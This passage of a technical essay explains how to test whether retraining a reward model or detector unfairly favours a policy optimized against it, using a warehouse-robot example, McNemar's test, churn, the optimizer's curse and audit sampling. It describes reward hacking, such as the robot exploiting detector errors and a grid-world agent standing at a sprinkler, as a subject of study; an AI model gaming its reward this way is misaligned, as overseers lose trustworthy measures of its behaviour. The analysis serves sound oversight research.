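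Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, make a similar adjustment when they count negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. They divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. When they trained the same image classifier twice, 6.4% of all images were negative flips, about 30% of the expected number.

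### What McNemar's test does and does not test

The standard test for before-and-after verdicts on the same cases is McNemar's. Let b be the number of favourable flips among one policy's cases and c the number of unfavourable ones. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The null hypothesis is that the detector's overall acceptance rate hasn't changed. If that is true, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and z will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The test ignores cases on which the two versions agree. For a detector with two verdicts, it is equivalent to testing whether a policy's favour is zero.

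Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe 161 cancer patients whom doctors assessed before and after treatment. Sixteen gained a complete response and six lost one, so z is 10/√22, or 2.13, and the p-value is 0.033. An exact calculation, which treats each of the 22 changes as a fair coin toss, gives 0.053. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p value, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided value and here gives 0.035. They also calculated each test's false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded the intended 5%, while the exact test was much too conservative.

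In the example of the faulty detector, 5 flips are favourable and 45 are unfavourable, so z is −5.7. This correctly reflects the fall in the robot's acceptance rate from 90% to 86%, but random reversals caused the whole drop. With 45 flips in each direction, z is zero even though nearly half the penalties have gone. Because the test uses only one policy's cases, it can't show that the detector favours that policy more than another. Testing T requires a comparison between policies, such as the permutation test.

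McNemar's test also can't identify which flips are right, even in the version where b and c count the cases that only the new or only the old classifier gets right. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, lists comparing two classifiers on the same data among the test's uses. In the earlier example, where retraining corrects 20 errors in the bays and introduces five at the edge, z is 15/√25 = 3, which is good evidence that the new detector is more accurate on the test set. But z would be the same if the five new errors were scattered around the warehouse, where the robot could not exploit them.

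### How much changes when nothing changes

Churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model disagree. Accuracy only loosely limits it. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) compares a classifier that is right 90% of the time with an update that is right 91% of the time. If the update keeps every correct answer and fixes one case in a hundred, churn is 1% and there are no negative flips (cases that change from right to wrong). If it instead fixes all of the old model's errors and makes its own on other cases, churn is 19%, and 9% of all cases are negative flips. This is the maximum churn, because with two possible verdicts the models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, and their error rates add up to 19%.

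Much of the churn comes from training itself. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same network several times on the same set of small photographs. Accuracy was always close to 91.7%, but pairs of networks disagreed on about 8% of the images. Starting every run from the same initial weights reduced the disagreement to about 5.7%. Fixing the order of the training images as well eliminated it on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, which most engineers use, 3.7% of the predictions still differed because the hardware's arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable.

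Drawing new training data adds more churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied nine datasets of molecular and material properties. They made ten resamples of each training set by drawing examples at random with replacement, trained a network on each, and compared all 45 pairs. Depending on the dataset, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of individual verdicts changed. Averaging several networks trained on the same resample with different random seeds didn't reliably reduce the churn, but averaging networks trained on different resamples cut it by 40% to 54%.

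The engineers can use the same procedure to measure how much excess favour retraining produces by chance. They can retrain the detector ten times on the old images and labels, using a new seed each time, and score both policies' stored cases with all ten detectors. This gives ten values for the optimized policy's lead over the reference policy. Since T is the change in that lead, the spread of these values shows how much T varies without any corrections. If their standard deviation is 0.02, T between any two of these detectors has a standard deviation of about 0.03 (0.02 × √2). An observed T of 0.03 would then be unremarkable, but a T of 0.20 would need another explanation.

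The newly corrected detector should be compared with these ten retrainings, leaving out the detector that the robot trained against, because the robot has adapted to that detector's mistakes. If the corrections made no difference, the new detector would be just one more retraining and would have the largest lead of the eleven with probability 1/11. A test at the 5% level based on ranks alone therefore needs nineteen retrainings rather than ten.

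If the engineers also collected new images, as they did in the warehouse, changing only the seed gives too small a baseline, and they should resample the training images too. Neither baseline includes mistakes in relabelling, because every run reuses the same labels. To measure those mistakes, a second group would have to relabel the images independently.

The baseline also shows how flips should split between favourable and unfavourable. Two retrainings on the same data are interchangeable, so for a policy that wasn't trained against either, flips in the two directions are equally common on average. If each detector accepts 900 of 1,000 cases and they disagree on 60, there should be about 30 flips each way. Those 30 flips are 30% of the 100 penalized cases but only 3.3% of the 900 accepted ones, whereas both rates were 5% in the faulty detector example. Unequal rates are therefore not suspicious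 in themselves. The useful comparison is between the optimized policy's rates, the reference policy's, and those in the baseline.

### Hundreds of flips from one decision

Suppose the old labelling guideline counted any load over the painted line as a blockage, and the new one counts it only if less than 1.5 metres of walkway remain. After retraining, the detector classifies 340 of the robot's loads differently, 300 in the robot's favour and 40 against. McNemar's test gives a z of 14, but this overstates the evidence if 280 of the favourable changes come from the new guideline, because those all depend on a single decision and would mostly disappear if the engineers reversed it. Of the other 60 changes, 20 favour the robot and 40 go against it.

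Gupta and Joshi report real cases in which one setting determines many verdicts. Two configurations of the same math-answer checker disagreed on 49.9% of a set of correct answers written in different ways. Another checker had a rule that made it accept answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which errors on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though problem difficulty may explain part of it. By the usual formula for correlated samples, eight such attempts provide about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones.

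McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, so it needs adjusting when flips come in clusters. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, had this problem when they asked 33 patients and a relative of each the same 73 yes-or-no questions. They used a correction that treats each patient and relative as one cluster. For cluster k, with n_k cases, let D_k = (b_k − c_k)/n_k. The corrected statistic is

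χ² = (ΣD_k)² / ΣD_k²,

and it has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. If all the flips belong to one cluster, χ² is exactly 1, whether there are three of them or three thousand. If several clusters lean equally far in the same direction, χ² equals the number of clusters, so it takes at least four. With so few clusters the approximation is poor, and a plain coin-toss calculation requires six, since six tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time and five about 6%.

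For the warehouse, the engineers should cluster the flips by the labelling decisions behind them, such as each change to the guideline and each labeller's habits. If they can't tell which flips came from which decision, they can restore the old wording of one rule, relabel the affected images, and retrain with several seeds. They need several because each retraining changes some verdicts by chance. The flips that disappear in nearly every run belong in that rule's cluster.

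## What an honest correction does to the policy's reward

The detector that the robot trained against tends to score the robot higher than a fresh detector would, because training steered the robot towards cases that the detector overrates. A new version with fresh errors won't overrate those cases as much, so an honest correction should often lower the robot's score. An F of zero may therefore be higher than an honest correction would produce, and a change in the robot's favour could go unnoticed.

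### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper of that name. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate will on average be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate errs upwards.

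*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces examples in which every option has the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. Suppose the robot can set a load down in ten equally good ways, and the detector's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The detector then overrates the placement it scores highest by about 0.15 points on average. A second detector with independent errors would on average give that placement its true score, so a robot that always chose that placement would lose about 0.15 points per load under the second detector.

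The proof takes one line. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the one that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − truth(i) ≥ estimate(i) − truth(j) ≥ estimate(j) − truth(j).

The first step holds because no option is truly better than j, and the second holds because no estimate is higher than i's. The estimates are right on average, so the last difference averages zero, and the first difference must therefore average at least zero.

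The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks slowly as they move apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give new figures for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average; the original paper gave 0.22. As Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, the person choosing isn't necessarily making bad decisions. Likewise, a robot can choose a good placement and still score lower under a new detector.

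Errors that affect every option equally don't contribute to the curse. If a dirty lens makes all ten placements look more harmless by the same amount, the detector overrates them all, but choosing between them doesn't increase the error.

### How far the score should fall

For a detector that gives a continuous score, a few assumptions are enough to calculate the fall. On the reference policy's cases, let

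score = truth + error,

where the error is independent of the truth and normally distributed with mean zero and variance s². Suppose that optimization multiplies the frequency of each case by a weight proportional to exp(score/b), so a smaller b means stronger optimization. Policies take this form if training maximizes the score minus b times a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and if training finds the best possible policy.

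The weight is exp(truth/b) times exp(error/b), so it acts on the error separately from the truth. Multiplying the error's normal density by exp(error/b) gives, for an error e,

exp(−e²/2s²) · exp(e/b) ∝ exp(−(e − s²/b)²/2s²).

This is a normal distribution with the same variance but a mean of s²/b, so the detector overrates the optimized policy's cases by that amount on average.

Now let a new version have errors with the same variance, jointly normal with the old ones and with a correlation of r on the reference policy's cases. If the old error on a case was e, the new one is r·e on average, so the new version overrates the optimized policy's cases by r·s²/b. The truth hasn't changed and cancels out, which leaves

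F = r·s²/b − s²/b = −(1 − r)·s²/b.

The reference policy's own favour is zero, because both versions' errors average zero on its cases, so T equals F.

With s = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the old detector overrates the policy's cases by 0.5. F is −0.5 if the new errors are unrelated to the old ones (r = 0), and −0.1 if r is 0.8. Engineers who measured an F of zero when r was 0.8 might conclude that the retraining was neutral, although the new detector scores the policy 0.1 higher than expected from fresh errors alone.

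High correlations are probably common, since two versions usually share most of their training data. But a correction is also supposed to make the errors smaller. If the new errors have a standard deviation of s′ instead of s, the formula becomes

F = −(s² − r·s·s′)/b.

With r = 0.8 and s′ = 0.3, F is −0.26, and with no errors left it is −0.5, so removing more of the old errors lowers the policy's score more. A noisier version can raise the score if it keeps the old errors and exaggerates them. With s′ = 0.7 and the same r, F is +0.06, even though nobody favoured the policy.

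### Estimating the expected fall

The engineers are unlikely to know s, r or b. If the truth is also normally distributed, however, they can estimate the expected fall from two numbers that don't require any labels. One is the optimized policy's lead over the reference policy under the old detector, L. The other is the correlation ρ between the old and new scores on the reference policy's cases. When both versions have the same spread of scores on those cases, which standardizing them ensures,

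expected T = −(1 − ρ)·L.

If the truth has a variance of 0.75 in the example with r = 0.8, the lead is (0.75 + 0.25)/0.5 = 2. The correlation ρ between the scores is (0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25)/1 = 0.95, so the expected T is −(1 − 0.95) × 2 = −0.1, as before. This is ordinary regression to the mean, in which the new version keeps a fraction ρ of the old lead.

The estimate assumes that the detector's errors follow the same pattern on the optimized policy's cases as on the reference policy's. The errors may well be larger for the optimized policy, because it produces cases that were rare in the detector's training data. An honest correction would then lower the policy's reward by more than estimated.

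Using plain retrainings as the baseline avoids the assumption of normal errors. Suppose the robot's lead over the human staff is 0.40 under the detector it trained against, and averages 0.33 under ten plain retrainings, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lead falls by 0.07 only because the errors changed. If the corrected detector brings the lead back to 0.40, T is zero, but the lead is 3.5 standard deviations above the plain-retraining average. The zero therefore needs an explanation, though it doesn't prove laundering, since an overbreadth fix could have the same effect.

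Detectors retrained on the same images repeat many of the old detector's mistakes, so they tend to understate how far an honest correction would lower the policy's reward. Detectors trained on separate images labelled by other people would give a better estimate.

### When selection does not inflate the score

The curse has a known remedy, which is also the main reason to doubt that the reward will fall. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, then choosing by the result. In the Gaussian example, the truth accounts for 75% of the variance of the scores, so a case that scores 2 points above average should count as only 1.5 above. Cases with that score really are 1.5 points above average, so choosing them doesn't lead to disappointment.

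If a detector's scores already have this property, one shouldn't expect an honest correction to lower the policy's score. Suppose the detector gives some loads a 30% probability of blocking the walkway, and 30% of them do. A later version with more information will raise the probability for some of these loads and lower it for others, but the average should remain 30%. Statisticians call such a sequence of estimates a martingale.

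A reader of Gelman's post was puzzled that the curse seemed to contradict this rule, then realized this was because the decision maker has only sample estimates of the payoff distributions. Detectors also learn from a limited number of labels. Avoiding the curse requires meeting several conditions.

The reward has to use the detector's probability itself. Suppose the detector correctly gives a certain placement a 45% probability of blocking the walkway, but the robot loses a point only when the probability exceeds 50%. A robot that leaves every load there is never penalized, although 45% of its loads block the walkway. A new version of the detector that gives some of those loads a 55% probability will lower the robot's reward.

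The probability must also be right for the cases that the policy selects. Suppose the detector gives each load in a group of the staff's loads a 10% probability of blocking the way, and 10% of them do. Four-fifths of the group are loads in bays, which never block anything, and the rest are loads photographed from a bad angle, half of which do. The detector is well calibrated on the group as a whole, but if the robot learns to produce only the second kind, half its loads will block the way while the detector still gives each one a 10% probability.

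The Bayesian remedy also needs a source of prior knowledge. Ben-Haim raises this problem for the remedy in general, and it is harder to solve for a policy that produces cases nobody has seen before. Wolf and colleagues note earlier findings that reward models are poorly calibrated at high rewards, and optimization moves a policy towards high rewards.

The engineers can check the objection by asking people who don't know the detector's scores to judge a random sample of the robot's loads, then comparing the share of blockages they find with the old detector's average probability. If the two match and the reward uses the probability, it is reasonable to expect F to be zero. If the old detector's average was 10% and people find blockages in 30% of the loads, an honest correction should lower the robot's reward.

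### When the policy has nothing left to gain

With a yes-or-no detector, a policy's score is highest when the detector accepts everything the policy does. If the old version already accepts all of the robot's loads, every flip on those loads is a new penalty, and F is minus the share of loads that the new version reports. If the old version accepts 98%, F can't exceed 0.02.

This ceiling makes a negative F uninformative. Suppose six of the robot's loads flip. All six must go against the robot, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 whether or not the engineers were honest. A laundered correction could produce the same result by adding six harmless penalties and leaving out a hundred that the robot deserved, in which case the evidence would be in the missing corrections.

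The ceiling affects T differently, because the reference policy is usually below it. Suppose a stricter new detector lowers the acceptance rate from 100% to 95% for the robot and from 60% to 40% for the staff. The robot's favour is −0.05 and the staff's is −0.20, so T is +0.15. The robot may have gained an undeserved advantage, or its loads may have been further from the cut-off. The engineers would have to examine the cases to find out which.

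Comparing the probabilities behind the verdicts can avoid much of the problem. If the new version lowers the blockage probability of a typical edge placement from 45% to 10%, no verdict changes, and F is zero. But the robot can now push its loads further into the walkway before the detector reports them, so later training may exploit a change that comparing verdicts would miss.

In the original warehouse example, the robot left 40% of its loads at the edge and the old detector reported about half of those, so clearing them all could raise the robot's reward by as much as 0.20 per load.

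### Four rounds with a judge the policy could not influence

The iterated training in Wolf and colleagues is probably the published experiment closest to an honest correction of this kind. The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these preferences and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

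The large judge stayed the same throughout, and the policy never trained on its scores. The policy affected which answers the judge compared but could not change the judge's standards. This rules out laundering by the labeller, which nobody could rule out in the warehouse.

Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the process. They trained the new reward model on only the latest preferences, on a sample from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. They scored the policy with the newest reward model alone or combined it with earlier ones, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. They started each round's policy from the original model, from the latest policy, or from a mixture of the two.

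Restarts worked best when combined with all the preferences collected so far. With that combination, the gap between the trained reward model's scores and the judge's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, policies that moved far from the original model ended up with negative judge scores, but by the fourth round, equally distant policies kept positive scores. For most methods, gains became small after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Policies that started from a mixture improved on average, but the most over-optimized runs didn't recover.

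The narrowing gap fits the prediction that honest retraining removes undeserved reward, but doesn't establish it. Wolf and colleagues scored each policy with its own round's reward model and with the judge, but they don't report how the next round's reward model would have scored the same policy. F is the difference between the two reward models' scores for that policy. The gap could have narrowed because the new reward model stopped overrating the old policy's answers, or because the new policy gave different answers. The score distributions are standardized, so they wouldn't show a general rise or fall either.

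Measuring F would only require keeping each round's answers to the 2,000 test instructions and scoring them again with the next reward model. Because the judge is fixed, the result would be a useful estimate of how far a policy's score falls when none of the labelling favours it.

The fall is not guaranteed to shrink to zero, even over many rounds. Wolf and colleagues discuss performative stability, a state in which retraining a reward model on the outputs of the policy optimized against it gives the same reward model back. In that state, F would be zero for a good reason. But the theorem that guarantees convergence to this state requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in what the policy produces. Wolf and colleagues point out that this generally fails in reinforcement learning, where a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

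### Corrections designed to lower the reward

Some retraining methods are designed to lower the optimized policy's reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces one called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts from a human-written reward function that a policy has learned to exploit. PBRR collects preferences between the optimized policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, then uses them to learn a correction that is added to the original reward.

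If the original reward ranks a pair of behaviours wrongly, either raising the better behaviour's reward or lowering the worse one's can fix the ranking. PBRR favours lowering the worse one's reward by penalizing any correction to the better one's. If the original reward already ranks the pair correctly, PBRR penalizes corrections to both. These penalties fade as data accumulate, so PBRR can still learn to raise rewards where necessary.

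F and T respond differently to the two kinds of repair. Suppose the optimized policy scores 0.9 and the reference policy 0.6, but people prefer the reference policy's behaviour. Lowering the optimized policy's score to 0.5 gives it an F of −0.4, and T is also −0.4. Raising the reference policy's score to 1.0 instead gives the optimized policy an F of zero, but T is still −0.4. A correction can therefore remove the optimized policy's whole lead even when F is zero.

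The choice matters for later training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for diabetes, motorway traffic and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the original reward function also rewarded the agent for standing at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered. Repairing it with an ordinary preference loss raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. That policy visited only three tomatoes, and the new policy learned to copy it instead of looking for the others.

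The experiments used simulated preferences based on the true reward, with 361 comparisons per round for the grid world and traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The researchers scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1. With three random seeds, PBRR matched or outperformed every other method in all four settings by the end. In a rerun with nine seeds, it was significantly better than each of the four other preference-learning methods in at least one round in every setting except traffic.

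It also worked when the original reward was too harsh, though it needed more comparisons in the grid world. This matters for overbroad detectors because a method biased toward lowering rewards could leave their false alarms in place. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse again when trained for much longer than during the repair, so a repaired reward can still contain errors that a policy can exploit.

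Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure how well the retrained policies do under the true reward. They don't report F, but their design makes a negative F likely whenever people prefer the reference policy. With such a method, a falling score is therefore not evidence that the labels were fair, since the training procedure favours a fall anyway. An unchanged score doesn't show that the reward is now right either. In a small example the researchers construct, the policy becomes better than the reference policy but is still not the best available. Every further comparison is then consistent with the reward, so the repair stops.

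### Retraining without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further in keeping the policy away from the labels, because it collects no new ones. Instead, it reweights the old pairs of replies by how much likelier the current policy is to write them than the starting model was. The weight before any adjustment is

w = [π_now(reply 1) · π_now(reply 2)] / [π_start(reply 1) · π_start(reply 2)].

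Retraining the reward model after every 100,000 training samples raised the final policy's win rate against reference replies, as judged by a separate model with 8 billion parameters. For a summarization model with 1 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two, averaged over three seeds. For a second model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with two retrainings, on a single seed.

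Much of this gain may not come from the reweighting. The method also penalizes the model for moving away from the most recent policy instead of the starting model. In a comparison with one seed, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method with two retrainings reached 71.7%. The reweighting was also very mild. The formula caps the ratio at ten and raises it to the power 0.001, so no pair's weight could rise by more than about 0.2%, although it could fall further.

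These results show that the final policies improved, but not how the retrained reward model scored the policy from before the retraining. F is again missing, and it would be especially informative here because the labels are older than the policy's training, so nobody could have chosen them to suit that policy.

The warehouse engineers could use the same idea as a control by retraining the detector on the images and labels from before the robot's training, with more weight on placements the robot now uses often. If the robot's score drops with this control detector but not with the corrected one, something other than the reweighted old evidence must explain the difference, such as the new images, the new labels or chance variation between retrainings. The control works only if the old images include some of those placements. If nobody had left a load half over the painted line before the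 robot did, reweighting the old images can't show how the detector should have judged it.

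## Separating genuine overbreadth fixes from favourable errors

The robot's reward rises by the same amount whether the new detector clears a load that left the walkway free or one that blocked it. To tell these cases apart, the engineers need audit labels, which are judgments by people who don't know the detector's verdicts or how the case affects the robot's reward. A small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates why the reward can't replace these labels. A language model had to substitute each digit in a string according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the end of the answer. Correct answers and hacks therefore received the same reward, and only audits could provide a training signal that distinguished them.

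### Four kinds of flip

Audit labels show which of the favourable and unfavourable flips are correct. For a penalizing detector, the four combinations are:

| Kind of flip | Detector's change | Audit label | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overbreadth fixed | Drops a flag | Harmless | Rises |
| Exploit closed | Adds a flag | Blockage | Falls |
| Wrongly cleared | Drops a flag | Blockage | Rises |
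| Wrongly flagged | Adds a flag | Harmless | Falls |

Count each kind as a share of all the policy's cases. If every flag costs one point, the policy's favour is

F = (fixed − closed) + (wrongly cleared − wrongly flagged).

Subtracting closed from fixed gives the policy's net gain from correct flips. Subtracting wrongly flagged from wrongly cleared gives the error asymmetry, which is zero if the detector's new mistakes help the policy as often as they hurt it.

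Without audit labels, genuine fixes are easy to confuse with errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares faulty verifiers with stricter ones and counts an answer as an "exploit candidate" if the faulty verifier accepts it and the strict one rejects it. This count includes both closed exploits and correct answers that the strict verifier wrongly rejects, so the paper treats the strict verifier as a stand-in for correctness, not as proof of it.

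When a detector is replaced, its changed verdicts can be a roughly even mix of genuine corrections and new errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded any program that passed a problem's original tests, of which there were about three. A newer suite has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the newer suite and found that only 47.6% were verifiably wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%, which accounts for failures clustering by problem). Most of the others failed because the new tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, assumed a different convention or hit a resource limit. If the newer suite had replaced the old one, roughly half the new penalties might have been undeserved. The audit covered only changes that would reduce the policy's reward, so it can't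 show whether errors are more common among changes that favour the policy.

### The warehouse audit

Suppose the engineers collect 1,000 loads from the optimized robot and 1,000 from the early robot, as it was before the detector's penalty entered its training. They get an audit label for every load, with these results:

| Old verdict and audit label | Kind of flip | Optimized robot | Early robot |
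|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmless | Overbreadth fixed | 45 of 100 (45%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Not flagged, blockage | Exploit closed | 17 of 150 (11%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Flagged, blockage | Wrongly cleared | 15 of 150 (10%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
| Not flagged, harmless | Wrongly flagged | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 5 of 700 (0.7%) |

The optimized robot's favour is (45 − 17 + 15 − 3)/1,000, or 0.040. The early robot's is (20 − 15 + 5 − 5)/1,000, or 0.005, so the excess favour T is 0.035.

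Correct flips contribute 0.028 of the optimized robot's 0.040, and errors contribute 0.012. An engineer could make a decent case for the new detector from these figures alone, because most of the favour comes from verdicts that are now right, and accuracy has risen from 75% to 79.4% on the optimized robot's loads and from 90% to 92.5% on the early robot's.

The rates are less reassuring. The new detector wrongly cleared 10% of the optimized robot's correctly flagged loads but only 2.5% of the early robot's. The usual test for two proportions uses the pooled rate, 20/350 or 0.057, and gives

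z = (0.100 − 0.025) / √(0.057 × 0.943 × (1/150 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.

If loads were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. Wrongly flagged loads don't offset the gap, because both robots have very few.

### Auditing cases that did not flip

Auditing only the 125 of 2,000 loads that flipped would be enough to calculate both parts of F, but it would not reveal the gap between 10% and 2.5%. Among the loads that the new detector cleared, 15 of the optimized robot's 60 were blockages (25%), as were 5 of the early robot's 25 (20%). These rates make the detector look about equally error-prone with both robots because they leave out the correct flags that it kept.

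Medical researchers have long known this problem. In discrepancy analysis, they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and run a further test only on patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says this method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. In a recent study, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, investigators ran a third test on 86 disagreements between two tests for respiratory infections. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them, but the investigators concluded that this didn't establish which result was correct and did not reclassify any results.

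Using a single test's result to decide whom to check is no better. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticizes two studies of police officers' ability to recognize drug use, in which only people who had failed the officers' evaluation received laboratory tests. Drug users whom the officers had passed were therefore missing from the results.

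The engineers don't have to label all 2,000 loads, however. They could label all 125 flips and a random fifth of the other 1,875 loads, counting each load in that fifth five times, which takes 500 labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Pinterest, which estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. It samples content more often if existing detectors rate it as risky, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. The detectors' scores affect which items are labelled but never influence the labels, and the same must be true in the engineers' audit.

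### Selective correction

Retraining can favour the policy without introducing new errors. Without the wrong flips in the table, the optimized robot's favour would still be 0.028, because the detector fixed 45% of the old errors that hurt this robot but only 11% of those that helped it. For the early robot, the rates were 33% and 38% respectively.

If the retrained detector had corrected its errors on the optimized robot at the same rates as on the early robot, it would have removed about 33 of the optimized robot's overbroad flags and caught about 56 exploits it had previously missed. These corrections would have lowered the optimized robot's reward by 0.023 per load, whereas the actual corrections raised it by 0.028. Inspecting the actual corrections one by one would not reveal this favour, because each one is right and the favour comes from exploits that the detector still misses.

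Yan and colleagues developed a training method that penalizes an updated model for departing from the old one, especially on cases the old one got right. In one experiment, it cut the share of images that only the old model got right from 6.4% to 2.4%, with almost no change in the overall error rate. In the warehouse, such a method might well reduce the number of loads wrongly cleared, but it doesn't affect which old errors the engineers choose to correct.

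Selective correction seldom needs a motive, because people naturally check the answer key when an answer is marked wrong and not when it is marked right. For example, *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research calculations in theoretical physics, first marked several of the GPT-6 Astra model's answers wrong. Consulting the experts who had written the problems then revealed subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in all these cases the corrected solution agreed with the model. The corrections are right, but re-examining answers marked wrong can raise a score and never lower it.

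OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 programming problems, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required a particular implementation or features the problem description didn't mention. An audit of problems chosen this way will rarely find tests that accept incorrect programs, since a model tends to pass those. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of another benchmark that looked for such tests, and human reviewers judged them the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. But an automated filter had chosen which tasks to review, partly from records of failed attempts, so the true share may be higher.

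*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of audit, which allows a rough comparison. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, experts examined only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt. They removed 86 after finding that the question or its reference answer was defective. The model's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. In absolute terms it fell from about 96 questions to about 91, so the whole percentage rise came from removing questions the model had failed. The removals were justified, but any defective questions among the other 104 stayed in, including any where the model's answer happened to match a wrong reference answer.

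GPT-5.6-Sol gained 31.4 percentage points from this correction, compared with 28.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 23.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures were not used to choose the questions. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, the experts checked every question regardless of how the model had answered. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26.2 points there, less than Fable 5 (31.7) or Gemini (27.6). Selective correction would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the sets are small and a third benchmark, CritPt, doesn't fit. The experts also ignored the model's answers when choosing what to check on CritPt, and GPT-5.6-Sol still gained the most, although its earlier score there came from a different evaluator. Still, the large gains on CMT-Benchmark suggest that most of the improvement was real.

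One-sided correction is the right policy when the old detector's errors were all on one side. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a hand check of 200 of these found one mistake. The paper's remedy is a small model that rechecks only rejected answers, so it can fix overbreadth or wrongly clear an answer, but it can never close an exploit. This limitation matters very little with some checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers on a maths benchmark and wrongly accepted none. They also point out that TinyV's own rate of wrong acceptances is unreported, so its error asymmetry can't be calculated.

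### Why the true label is not enough

Comparing wrong clearances among correctly flagged loads can mislead because those loads may differ in how hard they are to judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, even though all of these answers have the same true label. Such a verifier would appear biased against a policy that attempted more of the hard problems.

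The same thing could explain the engineers' main finding. Suppose they divide the correctly flagged loads into borderline and clear-cut ones, using the old detector's scores:

| Correctly flagged loads | Optimized robot: wrongly cleared | Early robot: wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 14 of 100 (14%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Clear-cut | 1 of 50 (2%) | 2 of 180 (1%) |
| All | 15 of 150 (10%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |

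Within each row, the detector treats the two robots almost alike. The fourfold gap arises because the optimized robot leaves far more borderline loads, and verdicts on those are easy to overturn. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* makes the general point that slight shifts of the boundary can reverse previously correct verdicts on cases with little margin. The 15 clearances are still mistakes that raise the robot's reward, and the engineers should correct them, but they aren't evidence that the detector treats this robot differently.

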